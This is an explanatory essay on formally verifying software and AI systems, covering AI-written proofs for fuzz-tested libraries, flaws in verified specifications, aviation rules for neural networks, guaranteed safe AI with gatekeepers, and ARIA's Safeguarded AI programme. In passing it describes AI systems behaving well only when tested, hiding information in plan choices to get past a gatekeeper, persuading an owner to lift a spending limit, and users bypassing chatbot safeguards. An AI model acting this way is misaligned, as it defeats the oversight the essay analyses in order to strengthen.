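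Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. A fuzzing program feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to code and records any crashes. Each fuzz test contains a short program that passes an input to the library, sometimes with conditions that should hold afterwards. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into statements about every possible input.

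EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed condition or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it shouldn't). There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. The work took a few weeks.

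Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In one of them, certain inputs made libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of its allotted memory.

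The proofs are about compiled machine instructions, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. However, they assume a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux in which the program runs as a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all the code it needs. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and with a different version of the standard C library. The same source code compiles to different instructions there, so the theorems don't apply. They are still good evidence about those versions, because a mistake in the source code would often cause trouble on RISC-V too. Attempts to prove some targets failed altogether, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those as well.

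*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap. The x86 version of a simple program runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main part begins as the RISC-V version does. One text-comparison routine has 316 instructions on x86 and 14 on RISC-V. Zellic and V12 proved a security property for complete runs of one such x86 program, but they assume the exact processor of their test machine and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up.

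Google DeepMind applied the method to Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Its AI agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, according to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

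### Bugs in verified software

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties someone has proved instead of calling software "formally verified", since a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A claim of verification is also harder to check than a bug report, because it depends on definitions and models that few people examine. Keles points out that even seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler, turned out to have bugs, although experts had studied both for years. AI now produces far more verified software than such experts could review.

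Kleppmann and Keles are both right, because they are talking about different mistakes. A mistake in a proof does no harm, since the kernel rejects it, but the kernel cannot detect that a theorem is about the wrong thing.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still give wrong answers if the specification is too weak. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets it, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used this example in *Verified but Vacuous* and measured how common such problems are. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using another team's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of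 the accepted ones had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true of the result. For those, Dafny had proved little more than that the program finishes and its operations are well defined.

Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification. That figure makes the method look worse than it is, because its prompt never asked for postconditions, and a program can have a useful postcondition without referring to a separate file. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a proof tied to a separate specification for every program, but 11 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one collection of problems and 15 per cent on another, so many of the specifications probably didn't capture what the task required.

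An impossible assumption can also make a theorem worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI model that had to translate the statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The statement is false, since the right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean accepts a proof of the translated statement.

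The model of the software can be wrong as well. Researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database that keeps several servers in agreement, implements the Raft algorithm. Claude mostly reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, and the result passed every formal check but had little in common with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code. These examples support Tolmach and Klaus, although they work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in experts remaining necessary.

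Proving properties of compiled programs, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids this last problem because the proof is about the actual instructions. The statement to review is also much shorter than the proof. People still have to check the model of the processor, but only once for all the programs that run on it.

When the intended behaviour is defined only by another program, engineers have to test the specification against that program. Anthropic had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language and prove that it follows a formal description of Python. According to OpenNET, this interpreter and the standard one gave the same results on 99.95 per cent of 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but the evidence that the formal description matches the Python people use comes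 from a sample of programs.

The kernel must also be correct. An AI model that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted may find a bug in the kernel before it finds a real proof. Keles notes that people now discuss this possibility whenever an AI produces a new Lean proof, and that a separate tool for checking such proofs is becoming standard.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have long approved software by examining how engineers developed it. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to trace every piece of code to a written requirement, test every requirement and show that the tests exercise all the code. The requirements are stricter where a failure could be catastrophic.

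Passing such tests may reveal nothing about a neural network's behaviour. The network runs on a few loops of multiplication and addition, and one or two inputs may be enough to execute every line of that code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes between learned AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, and learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Developers can test a learned system before release as they would other software, but a learning system may change after they test it. The FAA plans to proceed step by step and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. The roadmap is a plan, so following it doesn't entitle anyone to an approval.

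EASA's guidance is more detailed. Its second concept paper on machine learning, also from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The model's weights must be fixed at the time of approval. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor whether the system stays within them during use. EASA also asks for generalisation bounds and evidence of robustness. In November 2025, it proposed formal specifications based on this work and opened them for public comment.

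These requirements address distribution shift, but a bound on average error can't come close to the one-in-a-billion level for catastrophic failures. A monitor around the network might reach it. The standards body ASTM has published a practice for such monitors, F3269, which applies the same idea as Simplex to aircraft functions too complex to approve in the usual way.

Suppose a landing network gets the runway's position wrong in one approach in a thousand, and a monitor compares its answer with a satellite position. If the monitor misses only one in a million of these errors, the pair fails once in a billion approaches. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to see three million errors without a miss to show this from real landings. That would take three billion approaches, as many as without the monitor. But they can also test the monitor by feeding false positions directly into it, as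 often as they like. If the monitor is a simple comparison, they can prove that it rejects every answer more than ten metres from the satellite position. They then only have to show that the satellite position is reliable, which they already know how to do. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, they can also use a verifier to prove properties of the network itself.

### Harms without a measurement or a definition

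Software agents can use some of these designs too. Suppose an AI agent shops for someone, and every payment goes through a small program that adds up the day's spending and rejects any payment that would take the total above 100 pounds. That program is a safety filter, and its proof is even simpler than the one for x. The agent can't spend more than 100 pounds a day, however large or badly trained its language model is.

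The filter can't check whether the agent bought the right things. It also doesn't control the agent's emails, which might deceive a seller or reveal the owner's address. To block a deceptive email, a program has to recognise deception, and nobody can write a rule for deception as they can for a sum of money. Developers use another language model as a judge instead, so the guarantee again depends on a neural network.

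Proof checkers have the same difficulty. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state exactly what the engine should do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat. Similarly, developers can prove that a medical chatbot never mentions a dose above a certain number, for instance by having a program check every number before it appears. But that doesn't prove the advice is good for a particular patient, which may only become clear months later.

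A proof about a filter also assumes that the learned part can affect the world only through the filter. That is reasonable for a network that sends one number to a motor. But the shopping agent also talks to its owner and could persuade the owner to raise the limit.

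## Should advanced AI be held to a standard of proof?

A program can enforce a spending limit because spending is easy to define and measure. Some researchers want to use the same design for much more capable AI, and to require developers to prove it is safe before anyone uses it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this position. Its seventeen authors include Wing and Seshia, as well as Szegedy, who drew attention to adversarial examples, and Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet strict safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. They argue that above some level of capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, and that testing alone can't provide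 it. ChatGPT was tested in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for understanding how a system works, but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers rely on approximate models, generous safety factors and tests of materials rather than a theorem that a real bridge will stand.

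Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, went further in 2023 and argued that only proof is enough protection against systems smarter than their makers. Suppose testers find and fix 990 of a program's 1,000 flaws. If every flaw is equally likely to cause an accident, accidents become a hundred times rarer. But an attacker who is better than the testers at finding flaws could still exploit one of the remaining ten. A proof that the program has no flaws of a certain kind holds however smart the attacker is, though it doesn't rule out flaws of other kinds.

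### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

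Control engineers already work with a world model, a specification, and a verifier. In the earlier example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the world model is this equation together with the limit of 0.1 on |w|. The specification is that |x| stays below 2, and the verifier does the calculation with the barrier function.

Even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verifiers, as Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. But nobody has to prove anything about the weights. The AI, which takes the place of the controller, can instead propose a plan along with a proof that the plan meets the specification. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before anyone carries out the plan. Proof checkers already handle AI-written programs this way.

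A gatekeeper can limit what an AI communicates through its plans. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the AI can hide ten bits of information in its choice among them. If the gatekeeper also demands a proof that only one plan meets the specification, the AI must either submit that plan or refuse.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. The grades for world models range from having no model, through a model that human experts have fully audited, to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Those for specifications range from having none to a complete description of everything people might want. Those for verifiers range from having none, through several kinds of testing, to a proof that people can read and check.

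Their definition of a guarantee is looser than a control engineer's because it also accepts tests that would cover every input if they ran forever. With 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts and a billion tests a second, covering every prompt would take more than 10⁸³ years. They therefore require a strong guarantee to include at least a known limit on how much remains unchecked when the tests stop.

### Modelling the world

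Much of the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough for such proofs. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. According to the talk, Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to verify that every sequence is safe for humans, which would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body, by contrast, has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

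Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less, namely machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each DNA order against a list without using any biology, but experts would need biology to write the list. A list of banned sequences can miss dangerous variants, since a sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two. A list of approved sequences would not let these variants through, but it would block every new sequence until experts had examined it.

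A world model can also be imprecise, as long as it leaves out nothing that could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people much as control engineers treat gusts of wind. The model would list everything a person might do, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for each possibility.

Requiring proof can make a system extremely cautious. Suppose a pedestrian stands a metre from the path of a self-driving car and could step into it at 3 metres per second. The car starts to brake as soon as the pedestrian moves, and slows by 7 metres per second every second. The pedestrian can reach its path in a third of a second. If the car can only brake, it must be able to stop within that time to rule out a collision, so it can drive at no more than 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 kilometres an hour. A model in which people look before they step would allow a normal speed,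 but the guarantee would then depend on people looking.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent for a thousand steps, but only 37 per cent for a million. Engineers would usually have to estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. By the 3/n rule, they would need three million correct predictions to show that ε is below one in a million, so very rare errors in the model are as hard to rule out as very rare failures of the system.

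Another safeguard is a monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a proven backup when they differ, as in the Simplex design. This helps only if the difference shows up early enough for the backup to prevent the damage. A falling voltage may give enough warning, but the first cases of a new disease may appear too late.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate enough models must be possible if AI becomes a serious danger, because a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. This does not follow, because model-free reinforcement learning already produces working controllers without an explicit model of the system. An AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least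 makes them explicit.

### Defining harm

Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Moving a problem can still be useful. The thermostat's proof replaced a question about every possible winter with a few simpler ones, such as whether a sensor is accurate to half a degree. The objection is strongest when the new question is as hard as the old one, as it often is when the specification has to define harm.

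Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need an exact definition of harm and a detailed model of the effects of each piece of advice. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a medical service measures harm by the number of complaints, a system can lower that number by making it harder to complain.

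A program could also learn the specification from people's choices, but several goals can usually explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea slightly more or much more, and a robot would need to know which before taking any risk to fetch tea. The learned specification is also typically a neural network that people can't interpret, so the guarantee would again depend on a network.

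These problems are smaller for narrow tasks, where engineers can write rules that are stricter than necessary. AI can also help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so people can decide which one they meant.

Threat modelling does not avoid the problem either, because a list of threats can be as incomplete as a specification. Making a good list is also much of the work of writing a specification. Once a threat has an exact definition, a proof can rule it out for every input the model allows.

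### Balancing a power grid

A power grid is a good candidate for a guarantee. The British grid runs at 50 hertz. When a power station fails, the frequency falls because the remaining generators slow down as they make up the missing power. If the spinning machines store E gigawatt-seconds of energy and the grid loses L gigawatts, the frequency at first falls by 50L/(2E) hertz per second. With E = 120 and L = 1, that is about 0.21 hertz per second.

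Suppose an AI decides which power stations and batteries to run, and the specification is that the grid frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The gatekeeper could accept only plans that keep one gigawatt of batteries ready to take over within two seconds if generation is lost. By then the frequency would have fallen from 50 to about 49.58 hertz, still within the limits. Checking a plan takes only simple arithmetic, however large the AI is. If a plan fails the check, the operator can use an ordinary plan instead.

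Engineers know the physics well and can estimate the stored energy, and the specification is just two numbers. The weakest part of the proof is the assumption that the grid loses at most one gigawatt at a time. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost almost twice as much generation as its reserves covered, and automatic systems cut off about a million customers to protect the rest of the grid. A proof that assumed the smaller loss would not have applied that day. The operator can plan for a larger loss, but has to pay for more reserves.

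A proof would be much harder to find if a neural network controlled the grid directly, because a national grid has so many state variables. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof of stability may be impractical here and hopes to use trained certificates such as neural Lyapunov functions, which are easier to check than to find.

### A general assistant

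Suppose someone asks a general assistant whether to stop taking a medicine. The consequences depend on whether the person follows the answer, misreads it, or passes it on to a friend with a different illness. If the world model allows every possible reaction, any answer could lead to harm, so only an assistant that never answers would meet the standard. If the model rules out some reactions, someone has to justify assuming that people won't react in those ways, and nobody knows how to do that.

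To prove anything, a verifier needs a specification as well as a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues' examples show that the specification can also be hard to make exact. For an AI that translates programs from one programming language to another, they require the new program to be equivalent to the old one, which can be defined exactly. For a household robot, they list "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which states a goal without defining harm.

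*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) suggests using control theory to obtain bounds that hold with high probability, which may be more practical for language models than absolute guarantees. In its toy example, the state is the list of a model's weights, the command is a training update, and a safety score is a weighted sum of the weights plus Gaussian noise. Engineers could then calculate the best updates with the methods used for LQG controllers. But Doyle showed that such controllers may tolerate almost no error in their model of the system, and nobody knows how much a real language model's safety score differs from a weighted sum.

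A law that required a proof of safety for every general assistant would amount to a ban, because nobody can yet state the theorem that developers would have to prove. People who consider the danger great enough may want such a ban. A more practical law would require proofs for particular powers, such as making payments or operating machinery, and other evidence for everything else the assistant can do.

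Even a perfect gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to go through it. Hatfield-Dodds points out that if a developer releases an AI that only answers questions, someone else can keep asking it what to do next and feed the answers to a robot. Ordinary software with proofs could replace some AI systems, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts it would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

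### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Ammann's plan is for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that received funding to develop guarantees for safety-critical uses. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

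In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI, and it later moved the £18 million set aside for this to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to show a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but writes that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper and succeeded Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA still lists grid balancing as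 a possible application, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software is easier to model than society. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that purely digital attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine, can exploit only a limited set of behaviours, which engineers could in principle describe completely. The call excludes attacks that deceive people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. By its estimate, purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs against them would leave most of that cost in place.

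ARIA combines proofs with attacks by independent teams for the rest. The call sets out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building software and proving it secure. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attacks are necessary because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight such projects with £22 million.

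ARIA has changed what it funds because AI can now write proofs with much less human labor. The proof for seL4, written without AI, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or around 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, ARIA could not secure much of the software that infrastructure depends on. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues correctly predicted that AI would take over much of this work.

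They also expected AI to make good specifications easier to write, but there is less evidence for that so far. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications to the call, programme director Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". The theory teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are still developing languages for writing world models and specifications.

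Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is also about the model and the specification, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't address it. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds already supported using AI to write verified software, and denied only that this could replace other work on AI safety. ARIA's programme has moved closer to that view, since it now mostly uses proofs to protect software from attackers who have AI, rather than to control the AI itself.
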